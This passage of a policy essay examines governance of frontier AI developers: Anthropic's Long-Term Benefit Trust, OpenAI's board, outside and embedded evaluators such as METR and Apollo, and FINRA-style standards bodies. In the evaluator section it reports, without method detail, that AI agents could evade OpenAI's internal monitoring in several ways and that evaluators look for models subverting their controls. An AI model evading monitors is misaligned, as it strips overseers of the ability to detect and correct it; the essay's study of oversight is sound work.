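The nearest thing to a public refusal came in November 2023, when an earlier board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. None of the three outside directors who voted to dismiss him held shares. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, an investor that had offered them jobs, and many of them had shares they expected to sell soon at a high price. Altman was back within five days, and D'Angelo was the only one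 of those outside directors to keep his seat. The dispute wasn't about releasing a model, and the directors explained themselves badly. But it shows that a board with an undisputed legal right to refuse may be unable to keep its decision in place if the people with money at stake can all leave.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic places its disinterested people outside the board, in a trust that elects directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would hold a special class of shares, Class T, with the power to elect a growing number of directors. The trust now elects a majority. Anthropic's share-offering filing describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and Anthropic (2026) says they hold no equity and are independent of its management and investors.

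Existing trustees choose new trustees, who serve one-year terms. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four of the five seats were filled in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Stubbs joined that October.

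This is a better answer to the question of money than OpenAI's, but it may have a gap. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a fund that may give to nonprofits. If the fund ever supported a charity that a trustee ran, that trustee would have an interest in Anthropic's share price without owning any shares. The law for executive officials covers this situation by counting the financial interests of an official's outside employer as his own.

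The trustees' power is mostly indirect. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article from shortly before the filing, reported that the trust could block major decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees can advise, and can elect and remove directors, but the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong analysis of the company's charter, found that Anthropic must also warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The warning gives the trust time to act through its directors.

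Acting through directors works only if the trust has filled its seats. In early October, four of the board's seven seats belonged to the trust, but one of those had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei. According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for five months, the trust's directors could have lost a vote to the management they were supposed to check. In its filing, the company promises the trust a majority of the *authorized* members of the board, so the same weakness returns whenever a trust seat is vacant.

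Even a full board might not stop a release quickly. If the trustees objected on Wednesday to a model Anthropic planned to release on Friday, they would have to persuade or replace their directors, and those directors would then have to overrule management. The trust has a right to be consulted on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy but cannot veto them. The board also has a safety and risk committee of two directors chosen by the trust, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a report by Reuters. That committee would be the natural place for a veto because it is small enough to act in a day.

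Anthropic has designed the trust to be hard for ordinary investors to remove. Before the offering, converting the trust's special share into common stock required the trust's own consent and large majorities of several shareholder classes. But others can change the voting structure around the trust. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to give its founders a special class of shares. The founders now hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, it follows the public shareholders' vote. The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

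Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, people who own shares could override people who own none, which reverses the Delaware rule in *M & F Worldwide* that let people with no stake in the controller's side of the deal stop those who had one. The company could fairly reply that somebody must be able to correct the trust if the trustees make a terrible mistake or a hostile group captures it. But the trust is meant to check the founders and employees, and they could also overrule it when it is right. OpenAI's employees did something similar in 2023 without a clause that allowed it.

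The founders would keep a large financial stake even after their promised donations. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80% of them, which would leave about $4 billion. The special share would let them give away even more without losing control. Doing so would weaken their financial motive to rush a release, but it wouldn't reduce ambition or sincere overconfidence.

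The trust is meant to limit the founders' influence, but it also exempts Anthropic from another check on them. Because the trust has power over the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. Reuters reported that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on the committee, which helps choose candidates for the board.

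The trustees' ability to judge safety is separate from their independence. They have experience in public health, national security, financial crises and physics, but none is mainly an AI researcher. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' experience might be enough for choosing directors, but a body that had to decide whether a model had passed a threshold would need its own technical staff.

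No public record shows the trust removing a director or preventing a release. Anthropic may never have proposed anything the trustees would oppose, or they may settle disagreements in private. Directors also have wide latitude, because Delaware law requires those of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic to balance shareholders' interests against its mission and the interests of people it affects, without setting how much weight each should get. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). OpenAI's condition that directors consider only the mission on safety questions leaves less room for such balancing.

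### Passing the decision to another body

When a judge withdraws, the court assigns the case to a colleague who has no shares in the party and doesn't work for the judge. A developer applying its own framework has no such colleague. Suppose that the chief executive of Halden Labs, the invented laboratory that raised its cyber threshold from 60 to 70 after its model scored 62, had recused himself. The decision would have gone to the head of research, who reports to him, owns share options and has spent a year on the model. If she withdrew too, her deputy would have the same conflict. Recusal can deal with a conflict that only one person has, such as a director's stake in a supplier, but everyone at Halden Labs has a stake in the release. The company therefore has to give decisions about the framework to people whose income and careers don't depend on it.

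The conditions in *M & F Worldwide* can be adapted fairly well to AI developers. Halden Labs would promise, before it had any test results, not to loosen a threshold or grant a waiver without a committee's consent. The committee's members would own no shares or options, and the chief executive could not remove them before their terms ended. They would see the unedited results and hire their own experts. If they refused, the chief executive could come back with new evidence or a safer model, but could not take the same request to another body more likely to agree. In the August case, the committee might well have agreed that the cyber test was too sensitive, but its members would have had no financial stake in that conclusion.

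The second approval is much harder to reproduce. In a buyout, the minority shareholders are a good check because they are the people the controller might cheat. If a developer releases a dangerous model, most of the victims will own no shares and have no vote, while its minority shareholders will often want the release as much as the founders do. A shareholder vote would add almost nothing as a safety check. Somebody else has to represent the public, and at OpenAI the two attorneys general have begun to do so by making the committee's power a condition they can enforce. However, they don't vote on individual models, and their offices weren't set up to do that.

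A developer also needs a rule for what happens while the committee is deciding. Keeping the existing threshold in force until the committee agrees to change it gives the company a reason to send members what they need quickly. It also means that a committee that is overworked or short of members can't approve a change by failing to respond. If silence counted as consent after a week, the company could send a thousand pages on Monday and release the model the next Monday. Emergency security fixes could go ahead at once, with the committee reviewing them afterwards. Halden Labs would lose some sales to delay under this arrangement, sometimes even when its chief executive was right about the change.

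## Outside evaluators and who pays them

A committee with the power to refuse a release also needs evidence that doesn't come from the developer's own staff. An independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a model or a developer's safeguards and reports its own conclusions, can supply some of it. But an evaluator can be free of the developer in one way and dependent on it in another, so it helps to separate five conditions:

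- Selection: who chooses the evaluator and can replace it.
- Payment: who pays, and how much the evaluator needs the money.
- Access: what the evaluator can see and whom it can question.
- Publication: who decides what the public may read.
- Consequences: what anyone has to do after a bad finding.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on selection and payment comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of industrial plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee. The auditor measured the plant's pollution and reported to the state regulator, which could cut off the plant's electricity or close it. An auditor who reported heavy pollution could expect to lose the client.

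Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, 2009 and 2010. They published the results in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013). Of 473 plants, they randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
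- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, which was higher than plants usually paid and enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

The technicians also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare those auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but about 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from bringing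 in more honest auditors.

Emissions at plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. If pollution were normally distributed, that would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

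The experiment tested these changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors might have become more truthful because the plant could no longer choose someone else, because the fee now covered the work, or because a technician might expose a false reading. The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which gives a hint of its effect, but by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the re-checks were real. A developer that copied only the central pool would have no good reason to expect the full 80% improvement.

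AI also differs from pollution in ways that make the system harder to copy. A technician can measure the same chimney again, and a second evaluator can rerun a benchmark, but nobody can easily re-measure a judgment about whether AI has doubled the pace of research. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors, but only a few organisations can test frontier models well, and they specialise in different dangers.

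### Bond ratings and Boeing's engineers

A natural experiment in the 1970s isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat study does. Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to charge investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In "Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?" (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds where the agency had more to gain, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

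Issuers also choose the agency, so they can hire whichever one promises the best grade. This became notorious after the American housing crash, when the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Many people without this conflict of interest also failed to foresee the crash, so the fees explain only part of that figure.

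At Boeing, the conflict of interest came from employment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own engineers certify on its behalf that parts of a design meet its safety rules. Boeing's engineers in this role have excellent access, but the company pays their salaries and decides their promotions. A 2020 investigation by a committee of the House of Representatives reported that, in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that the FAA had delegated too much.

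Delegation continues because the alternative is expensive. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Congress kept the system in 2020 but gave the FAA the power to approve the individual engineers who do the delegated work, and made it an offence for managers to interfere with them. An AI developer's in-house testers are in much the same position as those engineers, except that no public agency approves them or protects them from their managers.

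### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed for company auditors

Listed companies still pay their auditors, but American law has changed much else about the relationship. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved the accounts that Enron later had to correct. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

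The act moved the power to hire, pay and oversee the auditor from management to a committee of independent directors. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years, and a firm generally can't audit a company if one of the company's senior executives worked on its audit for that firm in the year before the new audit began. The act also made it illegal for officers and directors to mislead or pressure the auditor.

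The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for most of its work, so no single company can cut the board's budget. The board examines a sample of each large audit firm's work every year and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. These inspections resemble the re-checks in Gujarat, and there is some evidence that they help. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the board could inspect were more willing to warn that a client might fail than auditors in countries that kept the inspectors out.

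Inspection hasn't made audits reliable. The board's staff reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The staff choose many audits for review because those audits look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

A listed company must include its auditor's opinion unedited in its annual report, even if it is unfavorable, and the SEC generally won't accept accounts that the auditor considers materially wrong. AI developers have so far adopted the idea of an outside examiner without most of these rules.

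### METR at Anthropic

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access.

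Six METR staff members received company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions, but only in categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. The weakness, as Neely (2026) pointed out in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, is that Anthropic decides what falls into the categories.

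Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies had publicly promised the opposite in September. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, which would protect secrets but might discourage staff from talking frankly.

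METR published its first large report from inside Anthropic on November 5. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

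The public could read these conclusions but not most of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

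Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. Data showing how fast AI is speeding up research could also show rivals which methods work, and helping them catch up would worsen the race that worries Anthropic. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and a reader can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR has not always faced this problem. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risk were justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, noted that, apart from stated exceptions, none of the companies had withheld anything important to its conclusions. The conflict probably became sharper in November because the speed of research is both a danger sign and a commercial secret.

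Even so, METR's access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report that outsiders could not have found. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

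The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether the pace of progress has doubled. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and concluded from the November report that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic's policy, however, leaves that determination to Anthropic.

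### Who pays

METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. This removes the rating agencies' conflict over fees but not the one that Gujarat's auditors had over selection, because METR still depends on Anthropic to invite it back. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could reduce that dependence by using its power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but it had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

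Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a more familiar conflict. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. It conceded that money from a shared pool or from government would be better, but neither source exists yet. Stanciuc added in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Sarbanes-Oxley addresses a closely related problem, in which an examiner has other business to protect.

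Faculty, the specialist AI business that leads Accenture's evaluation work, could become dependent on Anthropic even if Accenture as a whole did not. Accenture might argue that it would depend on Anthropic far less than a small nonprofit could. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, less than half a percent of the firm's annual revenue of about $70 billion. But Enron's fees were also less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and they mattered much more to Andersen's Houston office, which handled the account.

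### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, both familiar to company auditors.

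Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during its six weeks there, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

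Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger team of six people working for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

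Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms for the other two, METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked like contract work, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused.

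The table leaves out selection, because the developer chose the evaluator in every case.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Measure how much AI speeds up research; review Risk Reports | Like an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Test models, their alignment and their safeguards | Like an employee's, under the September plan | No agreed standard for reporting in September |
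| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Look for attempts to subvert controls | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | Redactions; employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or other proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in one large training run; test the monitors | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Redactions and possible delays |
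| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A few models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning | Redactions; no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse models' internal workings during training | Its researchers work inside OpenAI | Mainly internal reports, with some findings made public |

Critics thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Narrow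 access is reasonable for a first pilot, but evaluators who must ask before speaking to someone will find it harder to discover a problem they didn't already suspect.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most troubling of these terms. Unreleased models are often subject to weaker rules already, and the ban also prevents the evaluator from telling the public how they behaved. OpenAI has partly made up for this by having Transluce send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee.

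### After a bad finding

None of the published terms obliges a developer to fix what an evaluator finds. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who said that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior on their own. She thought outside testing also needed, among other things, measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about a failed check, and a duty to correct the failure.

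METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows what an unfavorable finding can do without such a duty. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February Risk Report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim, based on other evidence that had appeared since the release, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The finding improved Anthropic's argument but came too late to affect the release.

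A bad finding may have had more effect at OpenAI. METR's "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems" (October 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began, and that agents could evade monitoring in several ways. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The Hugging Face break-in was at least as strong a reason for this change, and it's impossible to say how much METR's work added.

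An invented example shows why the consequences of a finding matter. Suppose an evaluator with good access detects 80% of a developer's breaches and reports 90% of those it detects. After redactions, outsiders have enough evidence to act in half of the reported cases, and they act in a third of those. The chance that outsiders act on a breach is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × ⅓, or 12%. If a developer would gain $100 million from a breach and lose $400 million if outsiders acted, its expected loss is $48 million, less than the gain, so the rule doesn't constrain it.

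Perfect access would raise the chance to 15% and the expected loss to $60 million, which is still too little. If the law instead required a penalty whenever the evidence was sufficient, the chance would be 36% and the expected loss $144 million, and the developer would keep the rule. These numbers are arbitrary, but most of the recent argument has been about access, which has limited effect if the evaluator's report has no consequences.

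A separate experiment in Gujarat offers some support for this. In "The Value of Regulatory Discretion" (2018), Duflo and her colleagues reported that doubling the inspection rate improved compliance only slightly. The extra inspections mostly turned up moderate violations, which the regulator seldom punished.

### Laws that would require outside evaluation

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that has not become law, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI backed it in September. Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than no law because it would have overridden so many state laws.

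A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require large AI developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The bill has divided the industry, with Anthropic at odds with Google, OpenAI and other large companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Companies that all accept outside evaluation in principle can still disagree about a law that sets how often it happens and prevents them from stopping it.

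Four months is about 17 weeks, and METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on a single question. Evaluators on that schedule would need much larger teams or have to repeat a routine set of tests, which might suit known dangers better than new ones. A fixed date would at least stop a developer from scheduling the evaluation after a model's release. But if developers still hired the evaluators, they would keep control of selection and payment, the two things the Gujarat experiment changed. A legislature could avoid this by charging developers a levy and having a public body assign the evaluators, with an exception for tasks that only one organisation can perform.

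The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Except in two cases, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own testing.

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. This saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates. But the developer makes the comparison, largely from its own tests, so a developer that underestimates a model's abilities could also skip the outside evaluation that might have corrected the mistake.

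The other exception applies when a signatory searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. An exception like this is necessary while evaluators are scarce, but scarcity depends partly on what the developer offers. If it pays poorly, allows two weeks for the work and insists on broad redaction powers, good evaluators may decline, and it could then claim to have found none. The exception would be harder to abuse if the developer had to publish the terms it offered and evaluators' reasons for declining.

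## Industry standards bodies and public enforcement

An evaluator's report has little effect unless someone can make the developer respond to it. In some industries, companies leave this enforcement to a self-regulatory organisation, a body they run or fund that sets and enforces rules for its members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one for AI. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have assigned enforcement to public officials, who often still have to enforce a document the developer wrote.

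### How FINRA works

The AI companies took their model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and punishes them for breaking its rules or federal securities law. The members pay for most of this through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading.

Federal law gives FINRA's decisions a force that a trade association's decisions lack. Almost every firm that trades securities for the American public must belong to FINRA, so a firm can't escape a rule by resigning. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm generally has to close its brokerage business. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, the largest penalty it had imposed up to then.

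The SEC supervises FINRA. After FINRA's board approves a new rule, FINRA must file it with the SEC for approval, as it did with the rule changes described in Investment Executive's *FINRA seeks reforms to modernize, ease costs*. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules and overturn its penalties. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board has 22 to 25 members: ten from the industry, the chief executive, and 11 to 14 public governors, who may not have significant business ties to brokers.

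FINRA's public majority dates from a scandal at its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which owned the Nasdaq market and was supposed to police it. In 1994 economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when competition might have cut it to 12.5 cents. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had failed to police the market and that dealers had too much influence over its regulatory work. The association settled by accepting 14 undertakings, one of which required substantial public representation in its governance.

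Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that on November 2 FINRA proposed replacing its public-majority board with a smaller one on which industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two. The smallest version would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. FINRA argues that it sold Nasdaq in 2006, that professional staff and independent adjudicators decide its cases, and that industry governors bring expertise. These arguments are reasonable, and the old rule may no longer be necessary. But FINRA must persuade the SEC both to approve the new structure and to release it from the 1996 undertaking, whereas Anthropic needs only its own board's approval to loosen its safety policy.

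Even with these powers, FINRA has not rid the industry of misconduct. In "The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct" (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that 7% of American financial advisers had a misconduct record. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

### Self-regulation without sanctions

The chemical industry tried a weaker version. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, chemical companies feared that governments would regulate them much more strictly. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to join. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and other matters, and reported their own progress. The association did not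 require outside audits and set no explicit penalties for falling short.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that federal law required each plant to report. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its industry, so that large companies would not look dirty merely because they were large.

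Companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in the same business. Once the programme was under way, members did not improve faster than nonmembers, and some results suggested they improved more slowly. A heavy polluter could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and leave the expensive work to others. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

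Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from nonmembers in ways that no adjustment captures. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to address this in two 2013 studies covering 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants, but cut accidents by about 69%.

The difference makes sense if companies follow voluntary codes when doing so is in their own interest. An explosion destroys the company's plant and kills its workers, so the company has good reason to copy a rival's better valve. Neighbours bear most of the harm from toxic emissions, so the company has less reason to reduce them. A voluntary AI body might help developers protect their models from theft, which they all want to do, but have much less effect on whether they delay a profitable release.

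American nuclear utilities built a stronger system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and reports the results to the utilities' chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, describes how the institute warned Philadelphia Electric for years about its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators there had slept on duty. The institute then condemned Philadelphia Electric's management to the other utilities, and the company's top executives left.

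Rees thought the industry policed itself because an accident at one plant threatened every operator, and because a federal regulator could close plants if the institute failed. Similarly, a catastrophe caused by one company's AI model would probably bring heavy restrictions on all AI developers. But no regulator has comparable power to close an American AI laboratory.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

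In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 14, 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA. It would operate under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board, and industry would probably have to provide most of the funding. The body would choose benchmarks and use models' scores on them to decide which count as frontier models. Developers would submit those models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

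The body would first design tests with the developers' help, but would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. In an emergency, it could coordinate a slowdown. The proposal would therefore take control of the threshold and part of the testing away from the developer.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were among those who praised Hassabis's idea for AI standards (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). About a month earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had suggested a framework based on aviation regulation (SiliconANGLE). The Trump administration also considered an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC would oversee it.

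The federal version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

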